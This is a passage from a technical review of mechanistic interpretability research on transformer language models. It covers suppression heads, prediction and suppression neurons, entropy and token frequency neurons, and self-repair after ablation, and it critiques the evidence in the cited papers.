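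The evidence is weaker in larger models. McDougall and colleagues report many heads in Llama models whose OV matrices have mostly negative eigenvalues. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that positive eigenvalues indicate that a head raises the logits of the same combinations of tokens that it reads, so negative ones suggest suppression. But McDougall and colleagues found no head in these models that was as clear an example as L10H7. Suppressing heads in larger models may respond to or write something more complicated than the vectors for single tokens.

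Tests in recent models are less direct. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined how the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 changes its answer when a question contains a negation. Replacing the outputs of five selected heads with their outputs for the question without the negation reversed 21.4 percent of the shift away from the original answer, compared with 2.1 percent for random sets of heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5 and 12.0 percent.

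For one of the five heads, L31H13, the researchers restored only what it reads from the answer tokens in the prompt. The original answer's probability rose by about 14 percent, which means that under negation the head was using those tokens to lower that probability. L10H7 similarly attends to a word and lowers its score. However, L31H13 seems to respond to the negation rather than to the model being about to repeat a token, so this may well be a different mechanism with a similar output.

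*Test, then Route* (2026) looked for the IOI circuit in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and found nothing as clear as the circuit in GPT-2 Small. The strongest head that carried the answer to the end of the sentence accounted for only 27 percent of the effect, and three of the top ten heads had a copying score of zero. If suppression is spread out in the same way, Gemma 3 is unlikely to have a single head that plays the role L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small.

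## Neurons that lower the scores of whole groups of tokens

Late MLP layers contain many neurons that mainly lower scores, each for a group of related tokens. A neuron always acts on the same tokens in the same proportions, unlike the attention head L10H7, which can lower the score of almost any word.

Because a neuron's output vector, w, is fixed, neurons are easy to study in bulk. With u(v) again for token v's row of the unembedding,

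effect on v = u(v) · w

Multiplying the neuron's output weight vector w by the unembedding matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is that token's number times the neuron's activation, divided by the scale of the final normalization. Researchers can therefore calculate the relative sizes of these effects without running the model.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined these effects in five copies of GPT-2 Medium. The copies have the same design and training data but different random seeds, so each began training with different random weights. Several patterns kept appearing in the late layers:

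- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One of them raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in most texts are years.
- Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a group. One lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and another lowers the same range of years.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space, which usually start a new word, and lowers tokens that don't.

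### Kurtosis and skew

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, which is far too many to inspect by hand. Gurnee and colleagues instead sort them by the shape of the distribution of their effects, using three statistics. Variance measures how widely the effects spread around their average. Kurtosis measures how much of that spread comes from a few extreme values, and skew measures whether the extremes lie mostly above or below the average. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give the standard definitions:

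kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

skew = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

Here z is the effect on one token, μ is the average effect and σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Because of the fourth power, a token four standard deviations from the average adds 256 times as much to the kurtosis as a token one standard deviation away. Cubing keeps the sign, so tokens far below the average make the skew negative. Subtracting 3 sets the kurtosis of an ordinary bell curve to zero, although some papers leave this step out.

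Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Three invented neurons would score as follows.

| Effect of the neuron | Variance | Kurtosis | Skew | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | 0.01 | 95 | 9.8 | Prediction |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | 0.01 | 95 | −9.8 | Suppression |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | Partition |

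A neuron with high kurtosis acts on few tokens, but those tokens may have nothing in common. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that other researchers had already identified as promoting a single concept and compared their kurtosis with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random ones in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Kurtosis is therefore a good way to find candidate concept neurons, though some will be false positives. Some of these are caused by "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the training data and whose vectors can be extremely long. A neuron can have a large effect on these tokens, and hence high kurtosis, without having any meaningful role. Gurnee and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating kurtosis and skew from the cosine between u(v)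 and w, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.

### Prediction neurons first, suppression neurons last

Gurnee and colleagues plotted kurtosis and skew by layer and found almost the same pattern in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the model, but at the very end suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them.

The pattern might have been a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found the same order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families, and used it as part of their argument that the last layers form a separate stage.

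Mor Geva and others argued in 2022 that MLP layers build a prediction by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues accept this but add that late MLP layers also suppress concepts, and that most of the suppression comes after most of the promotion.

### Firing just before the suppressed token

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is much more likely to activate when the next token is a year, such as "1970". Like the negative heads in the IOI task, these neurons often lower the score of the right answer.

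A neuron that lowers the scores of years can only be useful where a year is plausible, because lowering them has almost no effect when the model already gives years almost no probability. Suppose that a year follows a certain kind of phrase 80 percent of the time, but the earlier parts of the model give years a combined probability of 95 percent. A neuron that lowers the logit of every year by 1.56 brings this down to the correct 80 percent. It raises the loss by 0.17 when a year comes next and lowers it by 1.39 when something else does, so the loss falls by 0.14 on average, even though four out of five predictions get worse.

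Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons fire when a token from their group is plausible but not certain. They also found that a model often has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same group of tokens. They take this as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron computes an imperfect estimate of whether a token from the group, such as a year, comes next, and the sum of their effects is more reliable and better calibrated than any single estimate.

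A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging 32 neurons cuts the error variance almost in half if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, but doesn't reduce it at all if ρ = 1. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons whose weights exactly duplicated another neuron's, so similar neurons could still make different errors. But they list other possible reasons for near-duplicates, such as some being leftovers that were useful only earlier in training.

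The firing pattern also fits a different explanation. Suppression neurons might detect that earlier neurons have already predicted a year and partly reverse that prediction, as L10H7 does with names, rather than act independently of those neurons. McGrath and colleagues observed that late MLP layers can lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, which makes this a serious possibility. McDougall and colleagues settled the question for L10H7 by changing what the name movers contributed to its input. The equivalent test here would be to ablate the prediction neurons for years and see whether the suppression neurons for years still fire. Until somebody does that, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

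### The "-ing" probes

Lad and colleagues looked for evidence of voting with a different group of tokens. They built a dataset of examples, each with 24 tokens of context. In half of the examples, the final token was "ing", the end of a longer word, and in the other half it was a different token. They then recorded the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons for "ing" at the position just before the final token.

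They trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe is a classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a yes-or-no prediction. Some probes used only one neuron, while others used the k neurons that had been most accurate individually. If the neurons hold partly different information about whether "ing" comes next, a probe that uses several of them should be more accurate than a probe that uses one.

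Every probe on a single neuron was less accurate than every probe on a group. Probes on groups of prediction neurons even beat the model's average accuracy. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, some of which came close to the model's accuracy on their own. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues saw for year tokens, since a neuron that lowers the score of "ing" can detect "ing" well only if its activation depends strongly on whether "ing" is about to appear.

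The experiment shows that the neurons' errors are not perfectly correlated, which voting requires. This is a much weaker claim than Lad and colleagues' conclusion that ensembling plays a critical role in predicting the next token. A probe with more inputs will usually beat a probe with fewer, so a probe on 32 late neurons with no special connection to "ing" would probably also beat a probe on fewer of them. A comparison with such neurons would have made the result more informative.

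The comparison with the model also rather favors the probes. They were trained to answer one yes-or-no question on a balanced dataset, where random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The model has to rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary, and it wasn't trained for this test.

A probe shows what information the activations contain, not what the model does with it. We already know that the model adds the neurons' effects together, because the residual stream is a sum. The voting hypothesis makes the further claim that prediction and suppression neurons balance each other so that the final probability is about right. One could test this by ablating some of the neurons on each side and checking whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident about "ing". Lad and colleagues didn't ablate any of these neurons, so the hypothesis remains plausible but mostly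 untested.

### How the neurons develop during training

Neurons acquire these roles during training. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the kurtosis of neurons in OLMo 2 7B over 4 trillion tokens of training. It started near zero, as expected from random weights, then rose sharply early in training and levelled off. Kurtosis became highest in the middle layers (around 15 to 20) and the final layers.

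Another approach is to study universal neurons, which activate on nearly the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they would get after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy of GPT-2 Medium were universal. In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

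Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar definition to five copies of GPT-2 Small at checkpoints 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 to 5.56 to 5.71 percent. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90 percent in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers.

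This suggests that late neurons settle into their roles in the first quarter of training and mostly keep them. The evidence about suppression neurons is only indirect, because Nandan and colleagues compared activations and did not test kurtosis or skew. Most of the change had also happened before their first measurement, so they could learn much more about how universal neurons persist than about how they emerge.

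Setting the activations of all universal neurons to zero also changed the model's predictions substantially. Most of the damage came from the first layer, so this is weak evidence about suppression at the end of the model. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed very little. That is hard to believe, because they make up about 94 percent of the model's neurons, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

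### What the weights leave out

The kurtosis and skew test uses only a neuron's output vector and the unembedding, so it doesn't show how often the neuron fires or in what contexts. It also covers only direct effects and misses any changes the neuron causes in later components.

A more serious problem arises in newer models, where the same neuron can suppress a group of tokens in one sentence and promote it in the next. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activation can be large and positive but never more than slightly negative, so a neuron whose vector lowers the scores of years will almost always lower them. Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the residual stream. One, the gate, is rarely far below zero, but the other can be strongly negative, and then the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it.

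Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an example from OLMo-7B. The output vector of neuron 30.10972 lowers the score of "when", so the neuron would count as a suppression neuron under the rule for GPT-2. But a negative activation reverses the vector's effect, and in a sample of 20 million tokens, the neuron's activations ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. Its strongest effect is therefore to promote "when", which it does if the model is predicting something related to time but not yet that word.

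Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its input weights to separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, a method they describe as not very trustworthy. They counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. About half of the suppression neurons (206) have a gate that reads roughly the same direction the neuron writes to, or its opposite. Nearly all the rest write to a direction that is not close to either of the directions they read. If the guessed signs are right, many suppression neurons in this model respond to something other than an existing prediction of the tokens they suppress, which is some evidence against the idea that they only correct earlier neurons.

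These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. Gerstner and Schütze decided in advance to have 1,000 partition neurons, then set the kurtosis cut-off at about 231, high enough that no neuron fell into both groups. Gurnee and colleagues used 10 when they plotted skew. For a neuron that moves one group of tokens by equal amounts and does nothing else, a cut-off of 10 allows the group to include up to about 8 percent of the vocabulary, while 231 limits it to less than half a percent. Neither cut-off is wrong, but two papers may report different numbers of suppression neurons only because they used different cut-offs.

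With the stricter cut-off, 349,521 of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, or more than 99 percent, have none of the roles that Gurnee and colleagues describe. The share of neurons without a role varies a lot between models. Lad and colleagues report that in the Phi family, up to about 25 percent of the neurons in a layer are suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2. Most neurons in the Phi models are still unclassified.

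Some unclassified neurons may raise or lower the scores of several groups of tokens at once. A neuron that raises years, lowers parentheses and slightly raises the names of cities will tend to have a less extreme distribution than a neuron with a single role. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method that splits a neuron's vector into directions with high kurtosis, and applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. To check the result, they inserted output vectors into a prompt that makes the model describe a vector in words. Removing one direction from a vector made the tokens associated with it 87 to 90 percent less frequent in the model's answers, while removing a different direction made them slightly more frequent. A neuron with low kurtosis may therefore still have a clear effect on the vocabulary.

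A neuron can be important even if its effect on every token is small. Some neurons in the last layer barely change the ranking of tokens but change the model's confidence through the final normalization.

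## Neurons that change confidence without changing the ranking

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron tends to keep a long output vector only if the vector helps reduce the loss. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for important neurons among those with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Most were uninteresting because they activated mainly on the token that marks the beginning of a text. Neuron 23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, the last layer) was unusual because its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's, even though it had the 15th largest weights in the model.

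Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and a last-layer neuron has no later layers to influence. So this neuron's large vector seemed to serve no purpose. Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov had noticed similar neurons in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that these neurons act through the final normalization instead, and named them entropy neurons.

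To test this, they fixed the activation of neuron 23.945 at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of 23.945 greatly increased the scale of the normalization and the entropy of the prediction, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They also found an "anti-entropy" neuron, 22.2882, which writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers both the scale and the entropy.

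Fixing a neuron's activation by hand shows what the neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy, and warned that the true mechanism might be more complicated. Stolfo and colleagues worked out most of that mechanism.

### Directions with almost no effect on the logits

How much a vector in the residual stream changes the logits depends on its direction. In GPT-2 Small, a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the unembedding translates that direction into logits. Sorted from largest to smallest, the values drop sharply to almost zero around number 755. Stolfo and colleagues call the space formed by the dozen or so directions after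 the drop an effective null space, because a vector in it adds almost nothing to any logit.

They found this striking because leaving directions unused reduces a model's capacity to represent information. But GPT-2 Small does use these directions: six entropy neurons in its last layer write almost exclusively to them.

Split the final residual stream into a part p that affects the logits and a part q in the null space. Leaving aside LayerNorm's offset and its subtraction of the average,

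logits ≈ U × p / s, where s² = (|p|² + |q|²) / d

Here d is the number of entries in the stream, |p| and |q| are the lengths of the two parts, and U includes the normalization's gains. The null-space part, q, appears only in the scale, s, so if an entropy neuron makes q longer, s grows and every logit shrinks by the same factor.

In the proverb example, doubling s halves the logits.

| Token | Logit | Halved logit | Probability before | Probability after |
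|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| war | 3 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| peace | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The order stays the same, but entropy rises from 0.71 to 0.95. If the next word is "war", the model's loss falls by about 0.25, and if it is "love", the loss rises by about 0.25. When "war" is correct, the attention head L10H7 can fix the ranking by pushing "love" below "war", whereas an entropy neuron can only reduce the loss. The neuron's effect is like that of raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits before the softmax.

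The formula also explains why such neurons might need large weights. If q starts at zero, it has to become about 1.7 times as long as p to double the scale, and nearly half as long as p to increase it by a tenth. A smaller vector is enough if the stream already has a large component in the same direction as the neuron's output. If that component points the opposite way, the output shortens the stream and raises confidence. This is presumably how the anti-entropy neuron works, and it may account for some cases in which the entropy neuron lowered entropy.

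### Testing the mechanism by freezing the scale

Freezing the scale of the normalization, the usual approximation for splitting a logit into contributions, provides a direct test. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one last-layer neuron at a time on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured two quantities:

total effect = average size of the change in loss

direct effect = the same average, with s held at its value from the normal run

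Then 1 − direct / total gives the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalization. (It is only a rough share. The two routes can push the loss in opposite directions, and then the result can even be negative.)

The total effect of the six entropy neurons was much larger than their direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total. This was not true of 100 random neurons from the same layer. Stolfo and colleagues had picked the entropy neurons for their weak influence on the logits, so a small direct effect was expected, but ablating them still changed the loss, and most of that change disappeared when the scale was held fixed.

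Freezing the scale therefore makes these neurons appear to do almost nothing. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the approximation can also be poor for ordinary components. They removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 Small and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the estimate from a frozen scale. On average, the estimate was off by about 49 percent of the true effect's size. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result for random neurons, because Baroni and colleagues measured a raw logit, which changes whenever the scale does, even if the token's lead over other tokens hardly changes.

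Stolfo and colleagues also studied the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378, on ordinary text. They limited its activation to its average value, which removes its effect only where it is unusually active. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and considerably reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy". The text continued differently, but the neuron's activity kept the loss lower than it would otherwise have been.

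This is a hedge against overconfidence, which L10H7 also reduces.

### How widespread entropy neurons are

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in the last layer of every model they examined: two sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, ablating them changed the entropy of the prediction but rarely the top token. The strongest, 31.3228, lowers the model's confidence in the same way as 11.2378.

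The mechanism matters more in some of these models than in others. About 80 percent of the neurons' effect passes through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, compared with 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, then, even the best candidates act mostly through a direct effect on the logits.

One reason for the difference may be dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero during training and so encourages it to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix of the version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. This suggests that dropout helps to create the null space. It doesn't show that dropout produces entropy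 neurons, because the comparison was limited to one pair of models and to their unembedding matrices.

Entropy neurons don't have large weights in every model either. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) selected neurons in Llama 3 8B by their projection onto the null space and their even effect across the vocabulary. These neurons had shorter output vectors than the others in their layer. A neuron with a short output vector can still have a large effect if its activation is high. But entropy neurons were first suspected to be important because they had large weights even though weight decay penalizes them, and that reason doesn't apply to this model.

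### Hedging when a text repeats itself

Repeated text is a natural place to look for overconfidence. Once a passage starts to repeat, induction heads can predict each next token by copying, and the model assigns that token a very high probability. But the repetition can stop at any point. For example, a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" may well use "Mr." with a different name later.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated twice in a row. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation in the second copy at its average in the first. Capping neuron 11.2378 cut entropy by up to 70 percent, but capping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised it slightly, so the entropy neurons don't all make the model less confident.

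The 70 percent drop is small in absolute terms because entropy in the second copy is already low. A fall from 0.10 to 0.03, for example, would make little difference to most predictions. The passages are also artificial. In 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase, holding down neuron 11.2378 lowered entropy by at most 20 percent.

Another neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly during the first few tokens of a repetition, when the context provides the least evidence that the copying will continue. It also raises entropy on those tokens.

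To test whether induction heads cause this activity, Stolfo and colleagues disabled selected heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, where many heads attend when inactive. Disabling one induction head, L5H1, reduced neuron 11.2378's average activation in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of two other induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, made little difference alone, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect.

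L5H1 could be passing on information about which token comes next, or only the fact that the text is repeating. When the researchers replaced L5H1's output with its average over second copies, which removes information about particular tokens, the neuron's activation fell only to about 8. So most of the effect comes from a general signal of repetition. That signal isn't sufficient by itself, because supplying the same averages during the first copy hardly activated the entropy neurons.

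The route from the heads to the neurons is also mostly indirect. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution to the activation is not especially large and often has the wrong sign. Head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contribute strongly, so they may convert the signal into something the neurons respond to. Nobody has traced that part of the circuit in detail.

*INTRYGUE* (2026), a study of how to estimate uncertainty when a model answers questions from supplied documents, extends the basic result beyond next-token prediction on web text. It mean-ablated 30 entropy neurons while models answered questions from the conversational dataset CoQA. This consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

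### Token frequency neurons

With no information about the context, a model can still make a decent guess by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that the predictions of Pythia 410M move closer to these frequencies as the model becomes less certain. This suggested that a model could also adjust its confidence by raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

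The researchers used a variant of the frozen-scale test to look for neurons that do this. They ablated a neuron, restored the logits' original component along the direction of log frequency, and checked how much of the change in loss disappeared. Several last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M lost a substantial part of their effect on the loss. They called these token frequency neurons, and found more of them in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a much larger influence on how close predictions were to the overall frequencies.

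Token frequency neurons can change the ranking because they treat common and rare tokens differently, so they are a less pure case of confidence adjustment than entropy neurons.

The best-studied example is neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M. When it is more active, the model's predictions move towards the overall token frequencies and become less confident. The neuron lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that, on average, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

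Suppose three tokens make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of all text, and the context gives no information about which comes next. A model that exaggerates these frequencies, by raising each to the power of 1.5 and rescaling them to add up to one, predicts 70, 25 and 5 percent. A neuron that lowers the exponent to 1 reduces the score of the most common token relative to the others and brings the predictions back to 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the exponent had started at 0.5, lowering it by the same amount would have taken it to zero and made all three tokens equally likely, which is further from the true frequencies. Whether the neuron moves predictions towards or away from the frequencies therefore depends on the rest of the model.

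Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, use an exponent of this kind to describe the whole final prediction:

probability of token v ∝ (frequency of v)^λ × (contribution of the context to v)

They show that a single direction in the residual stream approximately encodes overall token frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. They recover this direction from the unembedding and token counts alone. The exponent λ measures how far the normalized final residual stream points in that direction. They see token frequency neurons as one instance of a more general mechanism, since any component that writes along this direction changes λ.

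In the Llama models, λ is high at the start of a passage and falls as the text becomes more informative. It stays high if the tokens are in random order, and jumps back up where the researchers splice one article onto another. In Llama 3.1 70B it falls below zero, so this part of the prediction lowers the scores of common tokens. This effect is therefore not limited to one neuron in a small model.

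The effect of neuron 23.417 on confidence also depends on the context. Stolfo and colleagues found that holding the neuron down on repeated text raised entropy, so its activity makes the model more confident there. This is probably because the model is already relying on the repetition, and the common tokens mainly compete with the copied one.

Liu and colleagues also changed λ directly while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct solved school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was 87.7 percent before the change, and multiplying λ by 0.65 at every token eliminated a net 14.3 percent of its errors. In one problem, the changed model ranked "invited" above a comma as the next token, and then counted the host of a party as well as the guests. Changes of the same size in a random direction only made performance worse.

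The benefit may not be general. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant. Choosing the best of several settings often produces a small improvement by chance.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing the scale of the final normalization, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues created such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number. They replaced one at a time and briefly continued training after each replacement so that the model could adapt. As controls, they gave ordinary GPT-2 models the same amount of extra training.

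In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons had the strongest entropy-neuron characteristics before and after the change, and both their large weights and the null space remained. In the original model, ablating all three lowered entropy by more than 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. After the change, ablating them had no effect on entropy or loss.

The absence of an effect follows almost directly from arithmetic, because a vector in the null space can't influence the logits if the divisor is fixed. It is still a useful check on the earlier work, since part of the neurons' effect should have survived if they had also affected the prediction in some other way. The fact that they kept their weights is less informative. The extra training lasted only 500 steps in GPT-2 Medium, which may be too short to remove a structure that no longer has an effect.

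Without the mechanism, the models' loss on a filtered set of test passages was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm, though longer training didn't close the gap. So GPT-2 doesn't need entropy neurons to predict text about as well as it normally does. But these models had time to adapt, so we can infer little from them about how much the original GPT-2 relies on entropy neurons.

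Confidence suffered more. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows that this is a misprint.)

The disabled neurons don't account for all of this. Entropy fell by almost 12 percent, and ablating the top three neurons in the original model produces only about a quarter of that drop. In a closer comparison using GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the top three neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. They conclude that the overconfidence has other causes as well. One possible cause is that components throughout the model now receive inputs that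 vary more in size than they can handle well.

GPT-2 XL doesn't fit the pattern. Its version without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than the control, with an entropy of 2.381 compared with 2.358, so removing the normalization did not make it more confident than extra training alone did. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original XL model also had the opposite effect from the one in smaller models. (Baroni and colleagues write that confidence increased, but it increased in the smaller models too, so they probably mean entropy.)

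Normalization also restrained the XL model's confidence in a different way, by limiting the length of the normalized vector and therefore the size of every logit. This limit does not depend on entropy neurons. Without it, the model's average loss on the unfiltered test passages was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median losses were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 passages caused the difference in averages. They contained tabs and other special characters that were missing from the data for the extra training, and the loss on some single tokens ran into the millions.

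### Prompts that contradict stored knowledge

The link with induction heads suggests that entropy neurons might restrain copying from the prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can follow the prompt and answer "Italy", rely on what it learned in training and answer "France", or give some other answer. They mean-ablated between 6 and about 14 entropy neurons, depending on the model, and counted how often the type of answer changed. For comparison, they also ablated 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

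The numbers below are percentages, with the average for the random sets in parentheses. The last two columns show how many answers of each type switched to following the prompt.

| Model | All answers that changed type | From another answer to the prompt's | From stored knowledge to the prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1 | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
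| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context and play a significant role in whether a model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge. The first claim has some support. In all five models, ablating these neurons led to more copying than ablating random sets of neurons, counting switches to the prompt both from stored knowledge and from answers that matched neither source. The second claim has much weaker support, because ablation clearly moved answers from stored knowledge to the prompt only in Mistral 7B. In three of the other models, it did so less often than ablating random neurons, and most of the new copying replaced answers that matched neither source.

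The effects are also tiny, as the mechanism would predict. The models in this experiment always chose the highest-scoring token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which token that is. A perfect entropy neuron would therefore have left every answer unchanged. The few changes must come mainly from whatever direct effect these neurons have on the logits. (In models with LayerNorm, its fixed offset could also tip a close decision, because it doesn't shrink with the rest.)

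Some other replacement values had large effects on some models. Setting the neurons to three standard deviations above their average changed the type of 99.5 percent of Llama 3 8B's answers, but only 1.0 percent of Phi-1.5's. Setting them to their most common value changed 93.8 percent of GPT-2 Small's answers and 0.1 percent of Pythia 1.4B's. Changes as large as those in Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 Small probably reflect damage to the model more than the neurons' normal role, so the mean ablations are better evidence of that role.

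### Confidence after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into a chat assistant, for example by training it on human-written answers and ratings, and can change the model's confidence considerably. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain the change. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights in each model, it selected the ten with the most even effect on the vocabulary. The base and post-trained lists contained mostly the same neurons, with very similar weights, and the study concluded that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence.

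That conclusion is a little too strong. Similar output weights show that post-training left the neurons' effect per unit of activation almost unchanged, but earlier layers could still activate those neurons more or less strongly after post-training. Comparing the neurons' activations on the same prompts in the base and post-trained models, then ablating them in both, would show whether post-training changes confidence through these neurons or in some other way.

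## How later layers compensate when a component is removed

When a researcher ablates a component, the input of every later head and neuron changes, and their outputs often change in ways that partly compensate for the missing component. This effect, called self-repair, makes important components look unimportant in ablation experiments. It has several different causes.

Rushing and Nanda measure it as

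self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. A resample ablation reduces this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing later reacted, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, then

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and later parts of the model have restored 60 percent of what the head contributed.

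For a head that lowers the logit, such as L10H7, compensation is negative. If removing a contribution of −0.5 raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives −0.3. The formula can also give a negative value for a head that raises the logit. If the head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.7 without it, the value is −0.2, because later components also contributed less to the logit instead of replacing the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

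The measure covers only direct effects, so it can't show whether other components take over the function of heads that mostly supply information to other heads, such as previous token heads.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named one form of self-repair after the Hydra, the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. They gave their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

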